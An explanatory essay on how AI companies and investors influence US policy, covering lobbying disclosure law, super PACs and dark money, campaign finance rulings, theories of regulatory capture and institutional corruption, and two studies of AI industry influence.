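# Legitimate Advocacy and Regulatory Capture in AI Companies' Political Spending

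## How companies influence policy and what US law allows

Corporate political activity is how businesses try to shape the laws and official decisions that affect them. In the United States, much of it is lobbying, in which a company or someone it pays directly contacts legislators or officials to influence a law or decision. Companies also join trade associations, file comments with government agencies, pay for election advertising, fund advocacy groups and go to court. AI companies and their investors have used these methods in disputes over whether government should regulate AI, how strictly, and at which level.

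A company may argue for the rules it prefers. It often knows things that legislators do not, such as what a safety test costs or whether anyone can meet a technical requirement, and people bound by a rule have a fair claim to be heard before it passes. But a large company also has money and access that most other participants lack, and its interests may conflict with the public's. It is hard to say when its influence becomes illegitimate, meaning that the company no longer just takes part in making the rules but has power over them that nobody granted it.

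Five organisations come up repeatedly in the American disputes. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and its president, Greg Brockman, has personally made large political donations. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and has supported more regulation than most of its rivals. Google develops the Gemini models and has lobbied in Washington since long before the current AI boom. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, builds AI models and has also lobbied there for many years. Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI start-ups.

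### Lobbying, trade associations and public comments

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers lobbying of the federal government. Whoever employs the lobbyists, either the company itself or an outside firm it hires, must register and then report every quarter. The act exempts small lobbying efforts. According to the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a person counts as a lobbyist for a client only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. A company with in-house lobbyists must register only if its lobbying costs exceed $16,000 a quarter, and an outside firm only if its income from the client exceeds $3,500.

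The time test has odd results. In one example from the guidance, two lawyers at a firm work for the same client. One talks to officials but spends only 15 percent of her time on lobbying, while the other spends 25 percent without talking to any officials. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register, however much the client pays it. Under the same rule, a chief executive who spends two days a month on Capitol Hill need not be named in the company's reports, although the cost of the visits counts toward the total it reports.

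The quarterly reports list the client, the lobbyists, the general subject, the chambers and agencies lobbied, and the amount spent. They show that OpenAI's federal lobbying grew. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, put its spending at $1.8 million for all of 2024 and more than $1.7 million for the first half of 2025. Lobbyists do not have to name the members of Congress they met or state what they asked for. The federal definition of lobbying also excludes "grassroots" campaigns, which urge the public to contact officials, and lobbying of state governments, which states track in their own registers.

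Congress's audit office, the GAO, checks a sample of lobbying reports every year. Its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) found that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for an estimated 94 percent of reports, but that around 22 percent of reports may have failed to properly disclose lobbyists' past government jobs. The law does not require the GAO to look for organisations that never registered, so these figures do not show how many should have filed and did not.

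A company can also lobby through a trade association, which collects dues from its members and registers in its own name. The association must identify any member that contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter toward the lobbying and actively helps to plan or supervise it. It doesn't have to name members that only pay dues and attend general meetings, and it can usually leave out active ones too if it lists its members on a public website. Outsiders therefore can't tell which members wanted the association to oppose a bill, which paid for the campaign, and which disagreed but kept quiet. Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025) notes that Congress, in a spending law for fiscal 2023, barred securities regulators from writing a rule that would require public companies to disclose their dues.

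Written comments on proposed regulations are the most open channel. Before an agency issues a regulation, it normally publishes a draft, invites anyone to respond, and posts most of the comments it receives. A company pays its own staff or lawyers to write its comment, and signs it. The Lobbying Disclosure Act does not count a reply to a published request for comment as a lobbying contact. Readers can see the argument and who made it, but they often can't see who funded the research it cites or what the company told the same officials in private.

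### Super PACs, dark money groups and lawsuits

Federal law bars a corporation from giving its own money to a candidate for federal office. But the corporation may sponsor an ordinary political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary contributions from employees and can give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. Google and Meta have such PACs, and Anthropic has filed to create one, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties*.

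The large sums go to super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Individuals, corporations, unions and other PACs may all contribute, according to *Registering as a Super PAC* by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law. The money pays for independent expenditures, meaning uncoordinated spending that urges a candidate's election or defeat. A super PAC must report donors who give more than $200. It must also report independent expenditures of $10,000 or more within 48 hours, and those of $1,000 or more within 24 hours in the last days before an election.

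Voters may still not learn who funded a political committee. Petry (2026), in *Money in Politics Roundup*, describes Kentucky 4th PAC, which appeared shortly before a 2026 House primary and spent $6.5 million supporting the incumbent, but did not have to report its fundraising until after the vote. In other cases the report arrives on time but lists as the donor another organisation that keeps its own donors secret.

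That organisation is typically a dark money group, a nonprofit that can spend on politics without naming its donors publicly. Many are "501(c)(4)" organisations, named after a section of the tax code. Tax rules forbid them to make campaigning for or against candidates their primary activity, which lawyers usually read as limiting it to just under half of their spending. These groups must report their independent expenditures, but they have to name only the donors who designated their money for that purpose. According to Petry, groups that hide their donors spent at least $1.9 billion in the 2024 federal elections, nearly double the previous record, set in 2020. Much of the money goes on to super PACs. Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026) found that the four main congressional super PACs, two for each party, took $197.7 million from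 their allied dark money groups between January 2025 and June 2026.

Fewer rules apply to advertisements about issues. Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, ran an advertisement that praised Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and asked viewers to call him and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* points out that such an advertisement may not count as political activity for tax purposes, because it does not tell anyone how to vote.

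Companies with federal contracts face a stricter rule and may not contribute to candidates, parties or super PACs. The courts have upheld the ban as a safeguard against firms paying for government business. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* (2026), by a practising lawyer, explains that executives may still give their own money so long as the company does not reimburse them. Anthropic, which won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, gave $20 million to Public First Action and told Transformer that it had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to an allied super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). On the other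 side, Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz are among the donors to Leading the Future, a super PAC network that backs candidates who favour lighter regulation.

For most of this period, nobody could enforce these rules. The FEC needs four agreeing votes for any major enforcement or policy decision, and by April 30, 2025, it had fewer than four members because President Trump had dismissed one commissioner and two others had left. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reported that only two members remained. The Senate was due to vote on two nominees on December 7, 2026, according to Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*. Their arrival would bring the commission to four members, any one of whom could block action. Committees still had to file their reports throughout, so there is a public record for the 2026 midterms, but nobody could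 penalise false or late reports.

Litigation is the last channel. A company can sue to overturn a law, defend itself against a regulator, or use the discovery process in a lawsuit to obtain documents from its critics. It pays its own lawyers, and the court record names the parties and contains most of the arguments, though judges may seal sensitive documents and the parties may settle on confidential terms. Companies also file briefs in other people's cases, often through associations. The Supreme Court requires the filer of such a brief to name outside funders but not its own members, so a company that helps fund a brief through its association dues can again go unnamed.

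### Where the courts draw the line

Congress tried in the 1970s to cap both contributions to candidates and spending by candidates and their supporters. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court upheld the caps on contributions and struck down those on spending. The Court reasoned that a large contribution can buy a favour, so the government may limit contributions to prevent corruption or the appearance of it. It considered spending on one's own message closer to speech itself, and thought a candidate who had no say in the message had less reason to do the spender a favour in return. The Court also refused to let Congress restrict some speakers so that others could be heard better. That refusal matters for the AI disputes because a common complaint about the industry's money is simply its amount.

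In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that corporations and unions were also free to make independent expenditures. Two months later, a federal appeals court held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that the law may not limit contributions to groups that only spend independently. It reasoned that if independent spending does not corrupt, giving money to fund it cannot corrupt either. The two rulings produced the super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited money independently of candidates. In the 2026 elections, an individual could give a candidate $3,500 per election and a corporation could give nothing, but either could give a super PAC any amount, unless the corporation was a federal contractor.

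Eight of the nine justices in *Citizens United* agreed that the government may require political spenders to disclose their donors. Some groups can still keep their donors secret because Congress has not passed a law requiring them to disclose. The DISCLOSE Act, a bill that would have required this, passed the House in 2010. That September, 59 senators voted to advance it, one short of the 60 needed. Later versions have also failed.

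These rules depend on super PACs actually being independent of candidates, and that assumption looks weaker than it did in 2010. Petry reports that both leading Republicans in the 2026 Texas Senate primary set up joint fundraising committees that listed a supportive super PAC as a recipient, an arrangement the FEC made legal in 2024.

The Supreme Court has nonetheless moved further in the same direction. On June 30, 2026, in *NRSC v. FEC*, it voted six to three to strike down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. The three dissenting justices warned of "untold harm" to the political system, as Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026) reported. The ruling does not let corporations give to parties, so its direct effect on AI companies is small, but its reasoning applies more broadly. In 2001 the Court had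 accepted that Congress could act against a donor's "undue influence" on an officeholder's judgment. Now, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the only corruption that can justify a limit is quid pro quo corruption, an exchange of money or favours for an official act. Campaign finance law may therefore no longer restrict a company's influence over a senator, however great, if there is no bargain between them.

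Bribery law is narrow as well. As governor of Virginia, Bob McDonnell accepted more than $175,000 in loans and gifts from a businessman who wanted state universities to study his dietary supplement. McDonnell arranged meetings for him and hosted an event. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), a unanimous Supreme Court threw out McDonnell's conviction. The Court held that an "official act" is a decision or action on a specific matter that involves a formal exercise of government power, or pressure on another official to take one. Setting up a meeting or making a call is not enough by itself, so selling access alone does not meet the federal definition of bribery, though prosecutors can still use a meeting as evidence of a larger bargain.

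Antitrust law mostly does not apply when a company uses government to injure its rivals. In the *Noerr* case of 1961, railroads had hired a publicity firm to turn the public and legislators against truckers, partly through material that seemed to come from independent groups. The Supreme Court called the deception reprehensible but held that it made no difference to antitrust liability, because the railroads were petitioning the government. In *Pennington* (1965), the Court also protected lobbying by large coal companies and a union for higher minimum wages in government coal purchasing, allegedly to drive out small mines. Under the resulting Noerr-Pennington doctrine, asking government for a rule is lawful under antitrust law even when the aim is to hurt competitors. The doctrine does not protect sham petitions. A lawsuit counts as a sham only if it is so baseless that no reasonable litigant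 could expect to win and the company intends to hurt a competitor through the burden of the process itself.

One outcome that companies seek from Washington is federal preemption, in which valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. The word also describes a statute written to displace state law. If a state makes AI developers publish their safety plans, and Congress then passes a law forbidding states to impose such duties, the state requirement becomes unenforceable, even if Congress puts nothing in its place. A company that objects to rules in many states can therefore defeat them all with one federal statute, and a company that wants a single strict national standard can seek it the same way.

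Almost everything in the American disputes over AI is presumptively legal under these rules: the lobbying against SB 1047, a California safety bill; the campaign since 2025 to override state AI laws; the super PACs of the 2026 midterms; and, unless a court finds otherwise, the subpoenas that OpenAI sent to advocacy groups. The courts protected a wide range of political activity because they feared giving officials the power to decide whose political speech has too much influence, not because they thought such influence was harmless. A campaign can therefore be legal whether it is honest advocacy or turns a law away from the public's interest and toward the company's.

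## What regulatory capture means and how it could be proved

Regulatory capture is the scholarly term for what happens when an industry, by its own actions, turns a law or a regulator away from the public interest and toward its own. Critics of AI companies allege capture when governments weaken or delay AI rules, while opponents of regulation allege it about the rules, which they expect the largest companies to shape. Economists and political scientists have several accounts of how capture happens but have paid less attention to what would prove it. Proof is unusually hard for AI because experts disagree about which policies would serve the public.

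### How the idea developed

The suspicion that regulators come to serve the industries they regulate is much older than the theory of regulatory capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, under which a federal commission supervised the railroads. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while doing very little of it, and to adopt "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that the letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted, not what the commission went on to do.

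The economist George Stigler turned the suspicion into a general theory in 1971. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and the government designs and runs it mainly for the industry's benefit. Many people had assumed instead that governments regulate to correct market failures. His examples included state limits on the weight of trucks and occupational licences. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his 1971 article, but later writers attached it to his theory.

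Stigler attributed regulatory capture to differences in how easily groups can organise. A rule that keeps out competitors may cost each consumer a few dollars a year, too little for most people to notice, but be worth millions to each of a handful of producers. According to ProMarket (2021), an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, he took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that a small, compact group can act together more easily than a large, scattered one. The producers can therefore pay for lobbying and campaigns, and offer officials jobs later, while the consumers do nothing.

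Stigler's method of proof was weaker than his explanation. He wanted researchers to infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it, writing that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". But nearly every regulation benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for winners will find them, as the economist Roger Noll warned.

Carpenter and Moss give an example from textile mills. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the federal limits on cotton dust once they had complied. He inferred that the firms now valued the limits as a barrier to new competitors. He may be right, but the firms may also have stopped asking because American law is hard to change or because the public supported the limits.

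Stigler had in mind industries that want more regulation. Carpenter and Moss add a second kind of capture, which they call corrosive, in which firms get rules weakened, left unenforced or removed. They think most of the recent alarm about capture concerns this kind. One of their examples is federal preemption. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. AI companies may likewise gain from stricter rules that burden their rivals or from the absence of rules, so whether a company pushes for more or less regulation does not show whether it is seeking capture.

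### Buying a policy or helping an ally

Later economists worked out what the purchase of a policy would involve. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, modelled trade policy as a kind of auction. Each organised industry offers the government a contribution that depends on the policy it adopts, and the government then picks the policy it likes best. The government cares about the total contributions it collects, C, and about the welfare of the public as a whole, W. It chooses the policy that gives the highest value of

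C + aW

where a is the weight it puts on a unit of public welfare compared with a unit of contributions. If a is zero, the government cares only about money. As a rises, an industry has to pay more for a policy that harms the public.

In a hypothetical case, an industry wants to replace a strict rule with a lax one. The switch would gain the industry $15 million and cost everyone else $25 million, a net loss of $10 million for the public as a whole. If a = 1, the government counts that as a loss of $10 million, which the industry can offset by contributing $10 million. The industry still comes out $5 million ahead, so the switch goes through. If a = 2, the government counts the same harm as a loss of $20 million. The industry won't pay that much for a switch worth $15 million to it, so the strict rule stays. The industry can buy the switch only if a is below 1.5.

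Stigler's point about organisation also fits the model. Suppose a = 1, but the people who would lose from the switch get together and offer 6 to keep the strict rule. The industry must now pay 16, and gives up. The losers can easily afford the 6, since they stand to lose 25. But if there are a million of them, each loses only $25, and few will bother to organise.

Goldberg and Maggi tested the model in a paper also called *Protection for Sale* (1999), comparing its predictions with US import barriers in 1983. The barriers broadly fitted the predictions, but they estimated that the government gave welfare many times as much weight as contributions. If so, an industry could buy only policies whose benefit to it far exceeded their harm to the public. The estimate covers one kind of policy in one year, so it provides little evidence about a new technology whose effects are uncertain.

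The uncertainty matters because the government in the model knows how much harm a policy would do. In the earlier case where a = 2, the industry can't afford the switch at a price of 20. If its lobbyists convince the government that the switch would harm the public by only 4, the price drops to 8, which the industry can pay. A company that changes what officials believe may therefore need to give them much less money. Changing their beliefs improves the decision if the lobbyists are right about the harm, but makes a damaging policy cheaper to buy if they are wrong.

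Much of what lobbyists do doesn't look like buying votes or persuading legislators. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) began with facts that other theories explained badly. Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. The typical contribution from a political action committee was well under $1,000. One careful study found that farm groups gained votes on a 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by only about $180, which seems far too little to buy a vote in Congress. Think tanks and public-interest groups with no money to give also got plenty of access.

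Hall and Deardorff's explanation is that legislators lack time and staff. A member of Congress cares about many issues but can work seriously on only a few. A lobbyist who supplies research, draft text and news of how colleagues will vote reduces the time and staff the member needs to work on an issue. In this account, lobbying is a subsidy to allies, who do more of what they already wanted to do.

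A senator may sincerely believe that state AI laws harm start-ups but have only one aide for all of technology policy. With a company's help, the senator can write a serious bill and find support for it. Policy may then move toward the company's position without anyone buying the senator or changing the senator's mind, because senators who hold the opposite view have fewer people to help them. It is hard to call this corrupt, and a charity that favours stricter rules can help its own allies in the same way. The objection is that some causes can pay for much more help than others.

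Researchers can't tell which of these theories is right just from whom a company lobbies. Foster (2021), in *Testing theories of lobbying*, warns that inferences from whether firms approach friends or opponents are very ambiguous. Researchers would have to know what a politician wanted before the lobbyist arrived, but they usually have to guess.

### Officials who share the industry's outlook

An industry can also win favourable decisions from officials who want nothing from it. The legal scholar James Kwak named this cultural capture and applied the idea to banking in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013). According to ProMarket's summary of his argument, regulators are more likely to adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group, consider higher in status, or know socially. Kwak argued that before the financial crisis, the banks won over federal agencies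 partly by convincing them that deregulation was good for the public.

Officials may also depend on an industry for facts. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise that they know little about technology seek expertise from the dominant companies, which have a stake in the answer. An official who wants to know what a safety test would cost an AI developer may have no better source than the developer. The developer's answer can be honest and useful but still omit facts that would support a stricter rule.

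Kwak has acknowledged that his theory of cultural capture is hard to prove. In a 2013 blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, he wrote that the difficult part was telling cultural capture from ideology. A regulator may favour light rules because she has spent years among bankers, or because she has read the arguments and finds them convincing. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he conceded that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one.

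Research on AI policy has the same problem. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, looking for shared ideas about the technology, including ideas of the public interest that came mainly from industry. Testimony can show that senators and executives talked about AI in the same terms. To show that the senators got those terms from the executives, a researcher would also need to know how the senators thought about AI beforehand.

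### Three things an accuser has to show

Carpenter and Moss wrote their account after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when they noticed that many people were blaming captured regulators without much evidence. They compare the problem to a murder inquiry. If a son argued bitterly with his father a few days before somebody killed the father, the police have good reason to suspect the son, but no court should convict him on the argument alone. In their view, anyone who claims that an industry has captured a policy should do three things:

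1. Give an account of the public interest that others can contest and could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy shifted away from the public interest, on that account, and toward the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

They call the account of the public interest "defeasible". It must be specific enough that evidence could count against it, and whoever offers it has to defend it. The account serves as the baseline for measuring capture.

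Carpenter and Moss count a case as capture only if the industry pushed policy away from the public interest "actively and knowingly". This requirement of intent excludes cases where an industry benefits by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or as a side effect of a rule that serves the public well. Carpenter and Moss accept that they will miss some real cases this way, but think that false accusations are currently the more common error.

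Few cases meet the full standard. Carpenter and Moss think the closest is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, a former federal agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market. In 1975 a Justice Department official told the Senate that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion in favour of the companies they were supposed to regulate. But even in the board's case, Carpenter and Moss find proof of the airlines' action and intent hard to pin down.

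They also insist that capture comes in degrees. Suppose a safety rule would be worth 100 to the public, and lobbying reduces its value to 60. That is weak capture, because the public is still better off with the rule than without it. If lobbying changes the rule so much that it leaves the public 20 worse off, the capture is strong, and the public would do better with no rule or an entirely new one. The difference matters in disputes over AI because opponents of regulation often treat the danger of capture as a reason not to regulate at all. To make that case, they need to show that capture would be strong, not just that companies influence the rules.

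### Why the proof is harder for AI

One way to set a baseline, which Carpenter suggests in a piece for ProMarket, is to look at the laws that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. Capture then happens when special interests move policy away from what a statute was meant to do. This approach works well when an agency fails to enforce a statute, but it is little help when the dispute is about whether to pass one, as most American disputes over AI are.

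Public opinion is another candidate. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) cites a UK survey in which 72 percent of respondents said they would need stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. But someone can want stronger regulation and still dislike a particular bill, and most people have no view on the details that companies lobby over.

A third approach is to add up a policy's expected benefits and costs, but for AI, experts don't agree on these or even on what to count. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve. The experts named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. The goals included innovation and competitiveness, which companies often cite against strict rules, and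 fairness and accountability, which their critics cite in favour of them.

Scholars with different baselines see the danger of capture in opposite places. Birhane and colleagues regard the claim that regulation stifles innovation as a narrative used to justify capture. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that lawmakers in a hurry to protect people from AI will expose them to capture by creating new rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, but warns that a central AI regulator would also attract pressure from professions that AI threatens, such as lawyers and doctors.

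People can agree on every fact about a company's lobbying and still disagree about whether it moved policy away from the public interest. Suppose a bill requires AI developers to pass an outside audit before they release a new model, and legislators remove the requirement after companies lobby against it. The change moves policy away from the public interest if audits would catch dangerous models at a reasonable cost, but closer to it if auditors don't yet know how to detect the dangers and the audits would mostly delay useful products.

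It is also unclear which baseline to use when measuring a shift in policy. The amended bill is weaker than the version its sponsor introduced, but it may be stricter than existing law if it adds other duties that companies did not have before. The most relevant comparison is with the bill that would have passed if the companies had said nothing, but nobody can observe that bill. Sponsors sometimes ask for more than they expect to get, so using the first draft as the baseline would make any ordinary compromise look like capture.

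The disagreement also makes intent harder to show. An accuser can usually establish easily that a company wanted an amendment, because the company may have said so in public. To show that it knowingly pushed policy away from the public interest, the accuser needs to know what its executives believed, and many of them may sincerely think that the audit would do more harm than good. The best evidence would be internal documents showing that the company's staff had concluded that audits would protect people at a reasonable cost, while its lobbyists told legislators the opposite. In that case the company would have acted against its own view of the public interest, whichever experts turned out to be right.

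Showing that an industry's influence caused a policy is a separate problem. *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter's chapter in the 2014 volume, lists other reasons policy might match an industry's wishes. Officials may be representing their constituents, or the industry's interest may coincide with the public's. A legislator from a district with many technology workers might oppose the audit without meeting a lobbyist. Federal lobbying reports can't settle the question because they don't show who met whom.

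Some of the evidence that might settle the dispute over the baseline comes from the industry itself. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) looks at an article in which 17 authors called for AI policy to rest more firmly on science. Five had ties to for-profit companies that the article didn't disclose, and one was Meta's vice president of AI research. Undisclosed interests are a good reason to check an argument more carefully, though they don't make it false. But if companies employ many of the researchers and decide which results to publish, they can shift the baseline, making their lobbying appear to serve the public.

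Capture can still be proved. A critic can argue that removing the audit was capture if the audit would have prevented serious harm at modest cost, and then give reasons to believe that it would have. Opponents can dispute those reasons. The conclusion is conditional, but it is more useful than an accusation that doesn't state its baseline.

### Two studies of AI companies' influence

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a table of ways industries influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

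| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| Status of industry figures | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Agenda-setting means shaping which questions officials discuss and how they frame them. The experts mentioned companies that warn of losing an AI race with China, and companies that present their own voluntary safety policies as the natural model for regulation. One former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, where they know far more than officials. The experts' emphasis on ideas and information over donations fits Kwak's theory better than Stigler's. But the interviews predate the industry's super PACs for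 the 2026 midterms, and donations might rank higher today.

Most of those who discussed what capture would look like feared weak regulation or none. Only three mentioned using AI policy to affect competition, which was Stigler's main concern, and two of them doubted that it applied. Wei and colleagues also cite a count in which industry hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. If lobbying works as a subsidy, that imbalance matters even if the lobbyists changed no legislator's mind.

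The numbers show how many experts named a channel, but they don't measure how often companies use it or whether it works. The sample was small and not random, and the table of mechanisms may have prompted some of the answers. Most of the experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion from their work.

Birhane and colleagues worked from news coverage instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do, and looked for them in 100 articles. They picked 25 at random from a collection researchers had assembled on regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. Two members of the team read each article separately,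 then met to settle their differences.

They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and at least one in all but 11 of the articles. Many instances involved arguments about regulation or the evasion of existing laws. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of the articles. Complaints about red tape were almost as common.

The results depended heavily on how the team chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of those from the researchers' collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters reports, so the totals can't be used to estimate how common each mechanism is. Much lobbying happens out of reporters' sight, so the low Reuters figure doesn't show that it was rare. Labelling the articles also required a good deal of judgement. Before discussing their differences, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and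 had none in common for 35.

A larger problem is how broadly the mechanisms are defined. The list defines lobbying as communication meant to influence decisions, which covers a company that asks for stricter safety rules as well as one that opposes them. "Playing victim" covers public complaints that rules are unfair, whether or not they are. The team's "elusion of law" category includes companies that ignore copyright or privacy law. Such companies may do real harm, but breaking a law is not regulatory capture unless the company's influence is why nobody enforces it.

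Birhane and colleagues say that they did not measure how much capture occurs, and that their results can't show whether the mechanisms affected regulation. Yet they also say policymakers should treat the breadth of capture as an emergency. The evidence supports a more modest claim, closer to their online summary's description of 249 "cases fitting capture patterns".

Neither study proves capture by the standard of Carpenter and Moss. Wei and colleagues did not try to settle which policies would serve the public, and Birhane and colleagues did not compare policies before and after companies intervened. Both studies provide good evidence that AI companies try to influence policy in many ways, some of which the public can't easily see. To show that an attempt succeeded and did harm, a researcher would need to compare successive drafts of a single bill or regulation with what each company asked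 for and, if possible, with the company's internal messages. The researcher would still have to defend a view of what the right policy was. It is easier to find out whether a company told the truth and disclosed its role, because people who disagree about the policy can still agree on the answer.

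## Tests for fair political influence

Whether a company used fair means to influence a law doesn't depend on which policy would serve the public, whereas an accusation of regulatory capture does. Fair means also don't show that the policy was right, since a fair process sometimes produces a bad law and deceit sometimes helps a good one pass. In *what is corruption?*, Levine warns against confusing the two questions. Corruption can't just mean that a political system produces results someone abhors, because in any large democracy other people will choose things that person considers wasteful or immoral.

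Political theorists disagree about what makes influence unfair when nobody has broken the law. Some object to the access that money brings, some to politicians' dependence on donors, and some to the power that comes with owning a large business. Others think most political spending isn't unfair.

### Legal influence that damages an institution

In the 1990s, the political theorist Dennis Thompson developed the idea of institutional corruption, which is influence that is often legal but weakens an institution's ability to serve its purpose. His main example was the Keating Five, five US senators who intervened with regulators to help one of their campaign donors, the savings-and-loan businessman Charles Keating. Candidates need contributions, and helping constituents is part of a senator's job. At least some of the five did not seem to have corrupt motives, but Thompson thought conduct like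 theirs could damage democracy as much as bribery does.

Thompson's *Theories of Institutional Corruption* (2018) compares bribery with institutional corruption. In bribery, an official gains personally and takes some action in return, and a corrupt motive connects the gain to the action. In institutional corruption, the official gains something useful for the job, such as campaign money, and the donor gets access. This exchange is corrupt if it happens under conditions that tend to subvert the institution's legitimate procedures, even if no one has a corrupt motive. Many real cases mix the two kinds of corruption.

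Suppose a senator personally meets anyone who has raised $100,000 for the campaign and leaves other requests to junior staff. No donor asks for a vote, but over a year the senator hears dozens of executives explain what a safety rule would cost and almost nobody explain what it might prevent. Thompson notes that studies have generally found no significant correlation between contributions and votes in Congress, but have found that big contributors get more access. He thinks donors who give to both sides of an issue probably want access, since they can't be trying to advance a cause.

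Critics ask who decides which procedures are legitimate, and they call the idea too broad. Bo Rothstein and Aiysha Varraich give the example of a union movement that gives money to a party, which then passes laws that help unions recruit members. That looks like both ordinary democratic politics and an exchange of money for favours.

Thompson replies that people can disagree about the ideal democracy and still share some basic principles, such as a fair opportunity for citizens to take part in decisions and hold their representatives to account. A legislature could allow most union donations but ban those from a secret fund that the members never approved, and it could also ban corporate donations that shareholders never endorsed. In his view, the line between legitimate and illegitimate influence "is not found but has to be drawn by rules".

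This answers the union example well, but it lets legislators who won office under the existing rules decide where to draw the line. Thompson himself observes that the leaders best placed to reform the system benefit from it. Anyone who wants to judge a campaign before legislators act needs standards that do not depend on current law.

### Dependence on funders

In *Institutional Corruption Defined* (2013), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig describes institutional corruption as a systematic influence that draws an institution away from its purpose, as a nearby magnet draws a compass needle away from north. Lessig thinks the need to raise money has this effect on Congress. James Madison wrote that the House of Representatives should be "dependent on the people alone", but members who can't run a campaign without large donors depend on the donors too. Lessig calls this "dependence corruption".

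Lessig defines corruption as dependence on funders, so a critic who uses his definition doesn't have to show that any member of Congress changed a vote to please a donor. His *A Reply to Professors Cain and Charles* (2014) compares such changes to liver failure, which alcoholism can cause but which is distinct from it. He adds that it matters whether the funders represent the public. Some small groups could do so fairly, such as the citizens in a well-designed deliberative poll, but large donors can't, because some people will never have the money to join them. His remedy would let Congress limit what people give to super PACs but not what super PACs or individuals spend.

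Richard Hasen, an election law scholar, argues that dependence corruption is an argument for political equality under another name. The objection matters in court because the Supreme Court has refused to accept equality as a reason to limit political spending. Lessig replies that the two concerns are distinct. If everyone had the same income but only a few people chose to donate, candidates would still depend on those few, who might want very different things from everyone else.

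That reply works, but Lessig's definition still doesn't separate good influence from bad. By his own account, the *Washington Post* "corrupted" the Nixon presidency, because its reporting weakened the administration and the public's trust in it. Few people would wish the paper had not published that reporting. Lessig accepts that deciding which influences to condemn is a further step. Thompson adds that the theory also misses influence that involves no donations. A lobbyist who travels and socialises with a politician may never contribute to the campaign but still has more chances to persuade than other citizens.

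### Business power and political equality

A large company can influence a government without donating to anyone, because it controls jobs and investment. Christiano (2010), in *The Uneasy Relationship Between Democracy and Capital*, argues that companies in a democracy have a duty to cooperate with the aims of an elected government. The duty goes beyond obeying the law and can require them to give up some profit, although it has limits. In one of his examples, a legislature passes a minimum wage because it wants low-paid workers to earn more, and it also wants them to keep their jobs. A company that responds by dismissing them defeats part of that aim, using a power that ordinary citizens don't have. Christiano is troubled by companies' willingness to use this power, not simply by their having it.

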